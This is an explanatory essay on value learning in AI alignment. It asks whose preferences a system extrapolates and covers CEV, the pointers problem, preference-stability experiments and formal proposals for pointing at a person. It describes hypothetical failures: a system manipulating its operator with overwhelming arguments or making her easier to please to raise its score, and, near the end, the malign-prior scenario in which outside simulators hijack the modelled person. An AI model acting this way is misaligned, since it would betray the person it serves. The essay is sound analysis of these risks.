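# Whose preferences a value-learning AI extrapolates, and what happens if it models the wrong entity

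## How a value learner gets from a person to a goal

Value learning is an approach in AI safety research in which an AI system infers its goal from evidence about a person instead of following an objective that a programmer wrote down. The evidence can be choices, answers, demonstrations, messages or, in more speculative proposals, a readout of a brain. The system uses this evidence to model the person, works out what that person prefers, and takes the actions that score best by those preferences. A system that models the wrong person, or something that isn't a person, can therefore work as designed and still serve the wrong preferences.

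The motive for learning goals is that written ones tend to fail. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research nonprofit, goes through a proposal that the computer scientist Bill Hibbard made in 2001: train a simple recogniser of happy faces and voices, then have a powerful system bring about as much recognised happiness as it can. The highest score on that goal, Soares argues, comes from mass-producing cheap animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser. Patches don't help much. If the programmers insist on real humans, drugging them scores well; if they forbid drugs, direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres is the next route. (Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.)

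Researchers still give much the same reason for learning values. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) proposes learning them from people's pairwise comparisons because hand-made value specifications are prone to error. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews the main techniques, including inverse reinforcement learning (searching for the reward function that would explain someone's behaviour), a cooperative version in which the human also teaches, and learning rewards from human feedback.

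### The chain from pointer to action

Soares sketches how a system that acts on its operator's intentions might work. The designers mark off one part of the system's world-model as the "model of the operator", write rules for extracting preferences from that part, and let the preferences set the ratings of possible outcomes. Spelled out more finely, the route has seven links:

1. A *pointer* picks out someone for the system. It may be a description ("the user"), a recording, a data source or a formal definition.
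2. The *referent*, $r$, is the entity at the other end. The intended referent and the one that the system in fact models can differ.
3. The system has some record of $r$'s behaviour.
4. From the record it fits a *predicted policy*, $\pi_r$. A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation $x$, the probability $\pi(a \mid x)$ of each action $a$.
5. *Extrapolation*, $E$, is a prediction of what $r$ would want with more knowledge, time and reflection.
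6. The result is a *utility function*, $U_r = E(\pi_r)$, which gives each outcome a number, higher for what $r$ would prefer.
7. The system takes the action $b$ with the highest expected utility, $\sum_o P(o \mid b)\,U_r(o)$, where $P(o \mid b)$ is its own estimate of the chance that $b$ leads to outcome $o$.

The step from policy to utility function has an old pedigree. In the original mathematics of expected utility, as the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky reminded readers of the SL4 mailing list, wanting is deduced from deciding: if a set of decisions obeys certain consistency axioms, some utility function summarises it. People's decisions often break the axioms. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers alignment theory, has the example of a diner who picks onions over pineapple, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms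 over onions. No assignment of numbers fits all three choices, so $E$ has to repair the policy as well as summarise it. (Even perfectly consistent behaviour fits more than one utility function.)

The utility function also has to cover far more outcomes than the record does. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) treats a person's values as a set of pairs, each containing an outcome and a number for how the person would judge that outcome if they encountered it. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had the chance to show it by running away from one. The system must predict such values from the ones it has seen. De Font-Reaulx thinks this is feasible because a person's values are related: someone who gets a flu shot probably wants to avoid the flu, and someone who wants to stay healthy will not want the scorpion. However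 far those relations extend, most of $U_r$ is prediction, and an error about who $r$ is will spread to outcomes on which the record holds no evidence.

### Why extrapolate at all

The standard argument for including $E$, rather than taking the simpler approach of having the system do whatever the person currently chooses, comes from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his *decision*, and uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred still wants box B. Giving him box A would honour his request without helping him. He would be disappointed and wish he had chosen box B, as he would have done had he known where the diamond was.

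Arbital lists three directions in which to extrapolate a mind. The easiest is to add missing facts. If a friend asks for orange juice and there is none in the refrigerator, you bring lemonade because you think the friend would want it if they knew. The second is to consider more arguments. For example, a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations would bring someone to give up a feud. The third is to add self-knowledge. Someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes sincerely believes they are acting out of kindness, but would drop the campaign if they saw how much of their motive was bitterness towards the people who wear them.

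A designer needs a procedure that takes knowledge about a mind and outputs a volition. Yudkowsky calls this procedure a "dynamic", and it is the $E$ in the chain. His version starts from a brain-state or an approximate model of one, which holds more information than a policy. The difference shrinks if the policy also covers hypothetical situations, because he describes the ideal result as what would happen if someone inserted new knowledge into your mind, had you think for a year, or watched your opinions over fifty years of growing up. In the chain, this corresponds to what $\pi_r$ predicts in situations that $r$ will never face.

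Yudkowsky says that extrapolating a person's volition may give a poor answer in three ways. *Spread* is unpredictability: perhaps you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and nothing available now determines whether you will. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain your volition to your present self, and it ranges from things you would accept at once to things you would find incomprehensible. When one person helps a friend, Yudkowsky thinks the helper shouldn't go beyond what the friend would readily agree to.

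Soares worries about extrapolating far from a person's current views, and better prediction doesn't remove the problem. If a very capable system searches for the moral arguments that would most change its operator's mind, it may find ones that work by inducing a breakdown or a religious conversion. Ideally the search would be limited to valid arguments, but nobody has a definition of validity to give the system, and asking a person to judge a dangerously persuasive argument exposes them to it, which makes their answer unreliable. Extrapolation is therefore not neutral, because somebody has to choose how far to go and by what steps. In some cases it is unclear whether to extrapolate at all. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help a man get cigarettes if he smokes only because he falsely believes that smoking barely affects his health.

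Yudkowsky's proposal applies the procedure to everyone together. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is, in his summary, what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we ..." and had matured further together. The first two conditions cover facts and reasoning. The third covers desires we disown. For example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing, so the extrapolated Fred rejects the plan. The last condition is included because people change through contact with each other, which a prediction of each person alone in a padded cell would miss.

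Further clauses limit what the system may do with the result. It should act where the extrapolations converge and where people's wishes reinforce each other, and leave options open elsewhere. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference in 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one in 60%. Preventing something should also need less consensus than bringing something about. Under the last two clauses, people's extrapolated wishes also settle which of their desires should count and whether to rewrite or replace the procedure. If the spread and muddle are too great, the system should stop visibly and safely rather than guess.

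Yudkowsky meant CEV as a first step that would ask humanity what to do next, and in the text he declared parts of it obsolete, including the rules about agreement and influence. According to Arbital, CEV is far too hard for a first attempt at machine intelligence. It remains the fullest statement of what extrapolation is for. Its *extrapolation base*, the set of beings whose preferences count, is humankind, which raises difficulties of its own.

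The result also depends on a particular mind. According to the account of extrapolated volition on the forum LessWrong, what is right for a person at a given moment depends on that person's actual mind at that moment. A pill that made you want to kill people would stop you from wanting to do what is right, but it wouldn't make killing right. An extrapolation from your mind after the pill would therefore have the wrong starting point, however carefully it was done.

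The procedure also doesn't guarantee that it starts from a mind. Yudkowsky says one could call a process a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" even if it replaced Fred with a potted plant and decoded the waving leaves, though he thinks Fred would object.

### Pointing at what someone values, and pointing at the someone

Alignment researchers already use the phrase "pointers problem" for something else. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, models a human as an agent who maximises expected utility, where the utility depends on variables in the agent's own picture of the world. Most of those variables are *latent*, meaning the agent infers them and never observes them directly. People care about trees, friends and the happiness of strangers, but their eyes receive only light. They also care how these things really are. Wentworth wants other people to be happy, and wouldn't settle for believing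 that they are.

An AI that helps such a person has to find what, in the world or in its own world-model, corresponds to the person's latent variables. This looks possible for trees, which form a pattern that even an alien could pick out. Sometimes nothing corresponds, as when a person values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that gets the correspondence wrong may learn to satisfy the person's estimate of a variable instead of the variable itself. In Wentworth's example, the AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They rank worlds lower when mass graves appear in news pictures but miss killings that no picture shows, so the AI concludes that they prefer genocides to stay out of the news. A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), warns that people use the name for several related issues.

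Wentworth asks what a person's concepts refer to, and takes the person as given. Identifying whose values to learn is an earlier step, and solving either problem doesn't solve the other. A system might find exactly what in the world matches Fred's idea of a happy life when it was supposed to serve Fred's sister. It might also correctly identify the sister but misunderstand what she means by happiness.

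The two problems share a technical root. Soares points out that "operator" must keep referring to the same person as the system's understanding improves, from a crude model of someone with a simple reward function to a changing organism of cells, atoms and quantum fields. If a system can lose track of what "diamond" refers to when it learns better physics, it can also lose track of whom "operator" refers to.

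### Referent sensitivity

How much this matters depends on *referent sensitivity*, which is how much the extrapolated preferences, or the actions that follow from them, change when one referent replaces another. If the extrapolation procedure and the system are held fixed, two referents $r$ and $s$ can produce differences at three places along the chain. A large difference at one place can occur with no difference at another.

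Start with the predicted policies. In a situation $x$, a natural measure of the gap is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi_r(a \mid x) - \pi_s(a \mid x)\right|,$$

which is 0 when the two behave alike and 1 when they never do the same thing. Suppose Fred would pick box A nine times in ten, and his sister, who has heard a different rumour, one time in ten. The gap is 0.8. But if both simply want the diamond, extrapolation removes the whole of it, and the system should fetch box B for either of them.

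The gap can also grow. Yudkowsky notes that an unsettled question about what kind of person to become may affect "hundreds or millions of other decisions". Two people who act alike almost every day, but would settle that question differently, have nearly the same policy and might end up far apart after extrapolation. What can't happen, if $U_r$ really is a function of $\pi_r$ alone, is that identical policies lead to different utilities. (In comparing utilities one has to compare rankings of outcomes and gambles, because the zero and the unit of a utility function are arbitrary.)

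Different utilities need not lead to different actions. Arbital predicts that nearly all extrapolated humans would agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips, but would still disagree about pizza toppings. If the only decision concerns paperclips, swapping one human for another who shares that preference doesn't change the action. Similarly, de Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. But when two options are nearly tied, a tiny change in utility can change the action. If $U_r$ rates them 0.51 and 0.49 and $U_s$ reverses those ratings, using $U_s$ instead of $U_r$ makes the system choose the other option, which leaves $r$ worse off by only 0.02.

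Experimenters can measure differences in policies and in a system's actions. They can't measure the difference in fully extrapolated utility because we can't run the extrapolation process, a limitation acknowledged in LessWrong's account. Claims about that difference rest on arguments, some of them good.

### Ana's account

Suppose a company gives an AI assistant a single instruction: serve the person who uses Ana's account. The assistant answers some of the mail, books travel and spends small sums. Its record is whatever passes through the account, which means searches, purchases, messages and clicks, each with a time and none with a name. At least four candidates fit the record to some degree:

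- Ana today, rested and paying attention.
- Ana when exhausted, who has the same password and makes different choices at one in the morning.
- Ana and her brother, who share the account, so that the "person" who uses it is two people.
- The chatbot that drafts Ana's messages. It isn't a person in the sense the company had in mind, and whether it has preferences of its own is disputed, but a good many of the sentences in the record are its work.

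## Choosing the person, the moment and the boundary

Suppose the company clarifies that its instruction refers to one human being, Ana. That rules out her brother and the chatbot, but the designers still have to pick a moment in Ana's life and decide where Ana stops and her tools begin. They also need a reason for having picked Ana.

### Which human

The company could have named whoever pays for the account, or Ana's manager, whose business takes up much of the mail. Each choice would change the predicted policy in different places. If the referent were her brother, the system would predict different trips and gifts, and a different reply when their mother asks who is coming for the holidays. It would still predict that the user cancels a duplicate booking.

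How much this difference affects the utility function depends on how much information specific to the person the designers give the extrapolation procedure. A procedure could use only what human minds have in common, such as wanting company and disliking pain, and work out what would be good for a creature of that kind. Ana, her brother and nearly everyone else would then get the same result. A procedure that starts from Ana's own loyalties, memories and grudges could give her a result that her brother would dislike.

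### Which moment

At nineteen, Ana would take the night bus and put nothing into a pension, but at seventy-five she would pay extra for the morning train. A system that models her at one age and serves her at another will get these choices wrong, even though it models the right person.

Ana's state matters as well as her age. Suppose a colleague sends her a rude email, and she can reply at once or wait. She replies at once with probability 0.05 when rested and 0.6 when exhausted, so the policy difference, as defined earlier, is 0.55. It is close to zero when she is deciding whether to book her usual train to work.

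A designer might try to avoid choosing between the rested Ana and the tired Ana by including her tiredness in the description of the situation. A single policy then covers how she responds to a rude email after eight hours' sleep and after four. This models her more accurately, but the designer still has to choose which part of the policy the extrapolation should start from.

Asking Ana which of her preferences should count might not settle the matter, because she could sincerely favour whichever ones she has at the time. On a good morning, she would probably tell the company to ignore whatever she does at one a.m. At one a.m., she might say that this is the only hour when she admits how much she hates her job.

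The designers also have to decide whether the pointer should follow Ana as she changes. If it stays fixed on Ana as she was at setup, then in ten years the system will be serving a past version of her. If it follows her, the system can raise its score by making her easier to please. Extrapolation partly addresses this because it allows for growth, but the designers still have to choose a starting point.

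*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured how much one kind of moral choice varies from day to day. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney, based on features such as years of life gained, dependents and time on the waiting list. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make them harder to recognise. The team recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second, and analysed the 19 and 52, respectively, who gave at least 300 answers.

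When nearly all participants favoured the same patient, each individual gave the same answer about 99% of the time. On the pairs that divided participants, people gave their own more common answer 86 to 90% of the time. Someone who gives one answer 86% of the time will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study never changed an answer to a repeated pair. Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, because on the divisive pairs people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. People changed their answers more often when their own weighting of the features gave the two patients similar scores.

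The team then fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Each model is a predicted policy, so this comparison comes close to showing how much a designer's choice of moment matters. The predictions differed for about 20% of pairs when the models were of the same person in different sessions, and for 25 to 27% when they were of different people.

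Some of that 20% comes from the method. When Boerstler and colleagues generated answers from a fixed set of rules, models fitted to different sessions still agreed on only 88 or 89% of pairs. The comparison with strangers is also uneven, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models of different days used one session each and so contained more noise. The true difference between changing the day and changing the person is therefore probably larger than the measured one. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), which also uses choices gathered over two weeks, reports that models of individuals made better predictions than models of groups. This suggests that a person's choices on different days are more alike than the choices of different people.

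The kidney studies used small, mostly American samples. Participants had nothing at stake, and the researchers didn't vary how tired they were. If Ana resembles the participants, choosing between her rested and exhausted selves will make little difference in cases she finds clear, but much more in those she finds close.

### Where Ana ends

The narrowest boundary is the brain. A model of Ana's brain without a body wouldn't get hungry, ache or run short of sleep unless the designers supplied those signals. If they leave the signals out, the model excludes exhausted Ana, so their choice of boundary also determines which moment they model. The model may also miss some of rested Ana's preferences, such as how much she would pay for extra legroom, which depends on her back.

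Notes and a computer change the policy in other places. Suppose an acquaintance asks Ana for a loan, and she has a note saying that he never repaid the last one. With the note she refuses nine times in ten. Without it she has forgotten, and refuses three times in ten. The gap is 0.6, which is larger than the gap between rested and exhausted Ana over the rude email. Including the notes can also bring the two Anas closer together. If she has written herself a rule against sending angry mail after eleven, and usually obeys it, exhausted Ana will behave much as rested Ana would. (The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's formal definition of a deliberating person supplies that person with a computer.)

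The drawback is that anyone who can change the notes can change Ana. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, demonstrated something similar. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles, and others rated current issues such as government surveillance of email. The survey was on a clipboard, and a slip of paper carrying some of the statements was lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed versions of those statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed on the page, now beside the reversed statements. The researchers then asked people to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which the trick had reversed.

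Participants failed to notice most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of their two. Even when the original rating was a 1 or a 9, almost a third of the reversals went unnoticed. Many participants argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier. Participants who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing the reversals.

These people may have had no real opinions, or they may have trusted a form they had just filled in more than their memory of it, which is usually sensible. Those who did notice the switch generally assumed that they had misread the statement. Either way, a person who reflects with the help of records will reason from whatever the records contain, and the effect may outlast the conversation. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*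 that people in such experiments sometimes come to prefer the option they had rejected, at least in the seconds after the switch.

Altering people's answers has limited effects. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) used political statements in Argentina and, unlike earlier work in Sweden, found no change in how people intended to vote. Participants were also less confident in the altered answers than in the unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, which suggests that they kept some of their original opinion.

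### What reflection does to a small difference

So far the gaps have all been between starting points. The designers also need to know whether reflection shrinks them or enlarges them. Let $d_0$ be the difference between two starting points on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that each round of reflection multiplies the difference by $k$. After $n$ rounds it is

$$d_n = k^n d_0.$$

The starting difference between Ana before and after a cup of coffee might be 0.01. If $k = 0.8$, the difference after 20 rounds is about 0.0001, and it hardly matters which Ana the designers picked. If $k = 1.2$, it is about 0.38. (The model breaks down soon afterwards, because the difference would pass 1 in round 26.) People who think the choice of moment will eventually stop mattering are in effect assuming that human reflection resembles the first case, while those who think the result depends on the path taken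 are assuming it resembles the second.

A single $k$ for all questions is surely too simple. Suppose a question has two settled views, at 0 and 1, and each round multiplies Ana's distance from the midpoint by 1.2 until she reaches one of them. Two versions of Ana that start at 0.495 and 0.505 finish at opposite ends. Two that start at 0.595 and 0.605 drift apart for eight rounds, but both reach 1 by round ten. The choice of moment could therefore make no difference to Ana's final view on one question and reverse it on another, where she happens to start near a dividing line.

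The kidney and clipboard experiments can't tell us which case is more common. They measure something like $d_0$, and the dispute is about $k$. Participants in the kidney study got no new arguments between sessions, and nobody asked them to think their answers over. Some of the variation may be noise, which would average out if a system consulted Ana at many moments. Some may be indifference: as Boerstler and colleagues point out, a person who rates two patients about equally can choose differently on different days without any change in how they decide. (They add that the patients would not be indifferent.)

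Consistent answers don't settle the matter either, because someone who gives the same answer ten times may still drop it after hearing one new argument.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman came nearer to testing reflection itself. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, from 2012, they gave professional philosophers and other people moral dilemmas in different orders, and the order influenced the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. In a 2015 follow-up, they made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. The order effects didn't shrink, so $k$ was not noticeably below 1 for that one short round of reflection. But extrapolation is supposed to predict the results of years of thought, learning and conversation, which involve much more reflection than a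 pause in a questionnaire.

A better experiment would start people from different states, take them through several rounds of argument and new information, and measure the difference after each round. Extrapolating to many more rounds would still be risky. With $k = 0.95$, a difference of 0.01 falls to about 0.008 after five rounds, and with $k = 1.05$ it rises to about 0.013. Few experiments could detect that gap, but after a hundred rounds the difference would be close to zero in the first case and at the top of the scale in the second.

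### The bad ruler

Without measurements, people argue from cases. Habryka (2026) takes an extreme one in a LessWrong post, *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, which asks what Putin would want if he had everything he needed, no longer had to fight to stay in power, and could learn any fact and make himself wiser. Habryka uses "CEV" to mean one man's extrapolated volition, which is looser than Yudkowsky's use. He guesses that Putin would want a world full of flourishing, fulfilled beings. Habryka doesn't claim that all minds converge, and allows that even humans may end up far apart.

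Habryka's main reason is that circumstances explain much of what dictators do. A ruler who depends on a small coalition has to buy off cronies and crush rivals whatever his own wishes, so Putin would lose that motive if he had nothing to fear. Habryka also thinks the climb to power selects mostly for competence, and he would put Putin at about the 90th percentile for evil rather than far beyond it. Putin has friends, presumably loves some people and shares most people's sense of beauty. His hatred of particular enemies might survive reflection, but Habryka thinks wanting to create endless new victims takes a much rarer psychology.

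This argument requires a weaker assumption than $k < 1$. Putin and Ana could end up far apart, as long as both end up somewhere acceptable. But the argument does require the cruelty to depend on fear, scarcity and false beliefs, so that removing them removes the cruelty.

Several replies deny this. Thane Ruthenis thinks that plenty of people enjoy power over others for its own sake, or enjoy having a group they're allowed to mistreat. A zealot who wants sinners in hell because God commands it ought to stop wanting this when he stops believing in God, unless hell has by then become part of his picture of a just world. Kaj Sotala describes someone whose hatred works like a compulsion, so that no amount of suffering is enough. Habryka struggles to see how that would survive reflection, since it looks like a loop a person would be glad to escape. The answer in the thread is that some people wouldn't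 want to escape. If they see that further thought would weaken their hatred, they can choose to think in a way that protects it.

Zach Stein-Perlman is more concerned that Putin wouldn't reflect well at all. People dislike changing their minds, and may not listen to an AI whose findings imply that they are bad. In the toy model, this means that $n$ is 0 and $k$ makes no difference. Habryka replies that Putin understands the value of intelligence and might have centuries to reflect, and that staying the same for that long would take effort. But Putin could become cleverer and better informed without examining his values, and might even lock them in, as another commenter points out. One participant raises the broader worry that many people don't have much of the analytical tradition needed to reflect on their values, and credits it to Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about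 philosophical problems in AI alignment.

The worry that a person might refuse to reflect applies most directly to a ruler who does his own thinking. A system that extrapolates his volition does the thinking for him, so its designers can set $n$ as high as they like. They then have to decide whether an answer counts as his if it comes from reflection he would have refused.

All the numbers in this debate are guesses. Habryka puts his confidence about Putin above 90%. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), a reply to him, gives a "very rough estimate" that 5 to 50% of people would still value the suffering of others after reflection. One commenter on the reply thinks that about 1% of the population has more sadism than empathy, and puts the risk at about 10% for those who gain power. The same commenter judged that about half of the hereditary rulers who had lived without much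 pressure turned out fairly well. This is an attempt at evidence, but the commenter gives no list of rulers or standard for judging them, and none of the rulers had undergone anything like extrapolation.

### The order of learning

The reply to Habryka also contains an argument that doesn't depend on how common cruelty is. In its thought experiment, Hitler gains perfect knowledge and the ability to rewrite his own mind, and his final values depend on which comes first. If the knowledge comes first, he discovers that the things he blamed on Jews had other causes, and his antisemitism loses its basis. If the ability to rewrite himself comes first, he notices that learning might change his ideals and locks them in before he learns anything.

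One commenter objects that learning is itself what changes a person. If the hatred rests on a false belief, finding out the truth will undo it at whatever point he finds out, and a Hitler who shuts out the truth hasn't been through an extrapolation at all. For beliefs there is a mathematical version of this point. Someone who updates correctly on two pieces of evidence, $e_1$ and $e_2$, gives a hypothesis $h$ a final probability proportional to

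$$P(h)\,P(e_1 \mid h)\,P(e_2 \mid h, e_1) = P(h)\,P(e_2 \mid h)\,P(e_1 \mid h, e_2).$$

Both sides equal $P(h)\,P(e_1, e_2 \mid h)$, so the order of the evidence makes no difference. To the extent that a value depends on beliefs, perfect reasoning should make it independent of that order too.

It is less clear what happens to values that don't depend on beliefs. Coffee and blue cheese taste bad to most people at first. Someone who persists may come to love them and be glad of it, while someone who gives up never misses them, and neither has made a mistake. The objector answers that such changes last only if they deliver something real. After a first course of prescribed opioids, he thought about them for a month, but when he tried them again he no longer enjoyed them. This suggests that some acquired tastes fade without intervention. But small changes can also accumulate with nobody correcting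 them. In a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander, Gandhi accepts money to take a pill that makes him slightly more willing to murder, and he then objects a little less to taking a second.

Giving Ana all the facts might not remove her dependence on the path. David Sobel explains why in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, a 1994 paper on theories that define a person's good as what they would want if fully informed. To know what some lives are like, a person may have to live them. If Ana lives them in sequence, the earlier lives affect how she experiences the later ones. After a life of luxury, for example, she can't find out how a plain life feels to someone who has known nothing else. If she forgets each life before the next begins, she still has to compare them at the end, and it is unclear how she would recall them all at once without the same distortion.

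There is also no outside standard for picking the best order. A designer can test a weather forecasting method against the weather, but has nothing to test an extrapolation against if what is good for Ana just is whatever the right extrapolation yields. Her approval at the end doesn't help much, because a brainwashed Ana would also approve of the process that produced her. Those who expect convergence can accept this and still hope that every reasonable order produces roughly the same result, which would make the choice harmless without making any one order correct.

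Another commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* suggests that the system could follow every order instead of choosing one, count the disagreement as what Yudkowsky calls spread, and act only on what the branches have in common. Designers could treat moments and boundaries in the same way, starting from rested Ana, exhausted Ana, and Ana with and without her notes. This would require only more computation where reflection brings the branches together, but the system would leave the matter open where reflection drives them apart. Somebody would still have to decide which starting points to include and how much weight to give each one, and the different versions of Ana might well disagree about those choices too.

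## Making the system find the intended person

Suppose the company has decided that its assistant should serve Ana as she is when rested and with her notes to hand. It still has to specify which person Ana is in a form a machine can use, because her name alone doesn't identify her. Alignment researchers have proposed three formal ways to do this. Paul Christiano would start from a recording of the person's brain. Vanessa Kosoy would look for agents who could have prevented the AI from existing. Tamsin Leake would use a unique computer file that the person once answered. These theoretical proposals call for searches over all programs or all possible universes, which no computer can complete, so a real system could only approximate them.

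### A recording of a brain

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, set out to specify a goal so precisely that one could in principle compute it. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for giving an AI a procedure that arrives at values, instead of giving it the values. Christiano's procedure has four steps:

1. Record one person's brain in detail, including what goes in and what comes out.
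2. Search through all programs for a simple one that reproduces the record. Call this program $H$.
3. Imagine $H$ connected to a computer, $T$, with unlimited speed and memory. $H$ can take as long as it likes, build pleasant surroundings for itself and simulate colleagues.
4. Take the number between 0 and 1 that $H$ finally produces as the utility, and have the AI act so as to make that number as high as possible.

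The brain data and the search rule are the pointer, $H$ is the predicted policy $\pi_r$, and the time spent with $T$ is the extrapolation $E$.

The number in the last step depends on how the AI behaves, even though a fixed computation produces it. $H$ has enough computing power to simulate the AI and the world around it, judge what the AI does there, and set the number accordingly. The AI doesn't have to run any of this. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a 2023 personal blog post, compares the definition to "the number of primes less than $2^{2^{100}}$", which is easy to state but very hard to compute exactly. Mathematicians can still estimate that number, and an AI might estimate what $H$ would say in a similar way.

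Christiano says this was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to something terrible if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He doesn't think it solves the problem of controlling AI.

He also has a reason to expect the search in step 2 to find the right person. Minds are fragile, in that a small error in a simulated brain soon produces bad predictions. He argues that this fragility, which critics raised as an objection, makes a person easier to specify, because observations quickly rule out any model that is slightly wrong. The difficulty comes from programs that match the record perfectly but model something else.

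### The simplicity prior

Infinitely many programs reproduce any finite record. One of them simply stores Ana's data as a list, prints it, and then prints zeros for ever. Something has to rank the candidates, and theorists usually do this with the *simplicity prior*, also known as the Solomonoff prior or universal prior. As Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains, it gives a probability to any string of symbols by considering every program that could output the string and giving more weight to shorter programs. If $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, its weight is proportional to $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so each extra bit halves it. After the system has seen a record $D$, the weight becomes

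$$w(p \mid D) \propto 2^{-\ell(p)}\,P(D \mid p),$$

where $P(D \mid p)$ measures how well $p$ fits the record. Suppose $p$ is 10 bits shorter than $q$ and they fit equally well. The fit cancels, and

$$\frac{w(p \mid D)}{w(q \mid D)} = 2^{\ell(q)-\ell(p)} = 2^{10} = 1024.$$

Ten bits is little more than one typed character, but if $p$ and $q$ were the only candidates, a ten-bit advantage would give $p$ 99.9% of the weight. Recording Ana for another year wouldn't increase $q$'s weight if both programs went on predicting her equally well, because new data changes the ratio only where their predictions differ. For example, $q$ would have the same weight as $p$ if it made some new piece of the record 1,024 times as probable as $p$ did.

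So the ranking depends on length and fit, and a program can score well on both without being a model of Ana. Christiano described this danger in *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011), four months before he published his own proposal.

One hazard is that the winning program describes an entire universe. Suppose our universe is deterministic and has short laws and a simple starting state. A program could then simulate the whole of it and read off the data at the place and time of Ana's recording. The address costs surprisingly little: picking one place out of $10^{100}$ takes 333 bits. A program that models only Ana's brain has to spell out her memories and the wiring behind them, which surely takes far more. The universe program gets them for nothing, since they follow from the laws. (If the laws involve chance, the program also has to specify how the relevant chances fell out, and the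 saving shrinks.)

The simulated universe contains Ana somewhere, but it has no obvious place to insert the new experiences that step 3 needs to give her. The simulation determines what Ana did last Tuesday, but to determine what she would do if she found herself alone with an infinitely fast computer, the program needs a further rule for altering the simulated world. The record contains only experiences that Ana really had, so nothing in it favours a sensible rule over a shorter, silly one. Christiano objects that we would have learned nothing about the human in isolation.

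Designers could try to require the program to have one part for the person's values and another for everything else. A participant in a later discussion of such models thought this wouldn't work because, with enough data, the search would find an excellent predictor structured in whatever way was most efficient, regardless of the intended division. The part labelled "utility function" therefore wouldn't contain a utility function.

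### Simulators with an interest in the answer

The other main hazard in *Hazards for formal specifications* is that the winning program contains somebody who is simulating Ana to influence the result.

Some of the short programs describe other universes with simple laws. Some of these universes might contain intelligent beings with far more computing power than we have. They could work out that people elsewhere rely on the simplicity prior, simulate Ana and her recording session, and write the resulting data somewhere in their universe that is easy to describe. A program that runs that universe and reads the data from that location would then reproduce Ana's record. But the beings decide what is written there, including what comes after the record ends. They can copy Ana faithfully until the system asks the question that matters, and then write an answer that suits them. They could also alter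 the simulated Ana's surroundings so that she gives that answer herself without noticing any interference.

If this program is 10 bits shorter than the honest one, it has 1,024 times the weight, and the AI serves beings with no connection to Ana. Researchers call the prior "malign" for this reason.

It isn't obvious that such a program would be shorter than the honest one. The usual argument is that the honest program has to specify Ana's location among all the places in our universe, most of which nobody would ever want to predict. Beings who want influence can concentrate on the few records that somebody will use for an important decision, and they can write in the place with the shortest description. But their program also has to describe their universe and the place where they write. Nobody has calculated the saving or the added length, and both depend partly on the programming language.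 The malign prior is a conclusion about an idealised mathematical object, and no one has observed such a takeover.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a case close to Ana's. People give sensor data to a predictor based on the universal prior and ask what a human in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. They act on the prediction immediately, but the predictor receives the true answer only after the year ends. A program that has made no mistakes so far can therefore cause harm before anyone corrects it. In Christiano's proposal, the program would never be corrected, because nobody will ever run $H$ with an infinitely fast computer.

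Christiano gave a fuller version of the argument in 2016, and people still disagree about it. In the discussion of *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, a skeptic points out that the simulators would need to understand the prior well enough to control it while using much less computing power than applying it takes. The skeptic isn't sure this gap exists. A respondent agrees that a malign program has to run a more efficient algorithm than the predictor that contains it, but says such gaps are everywhere because almost any problem has both fast and slow solutions.

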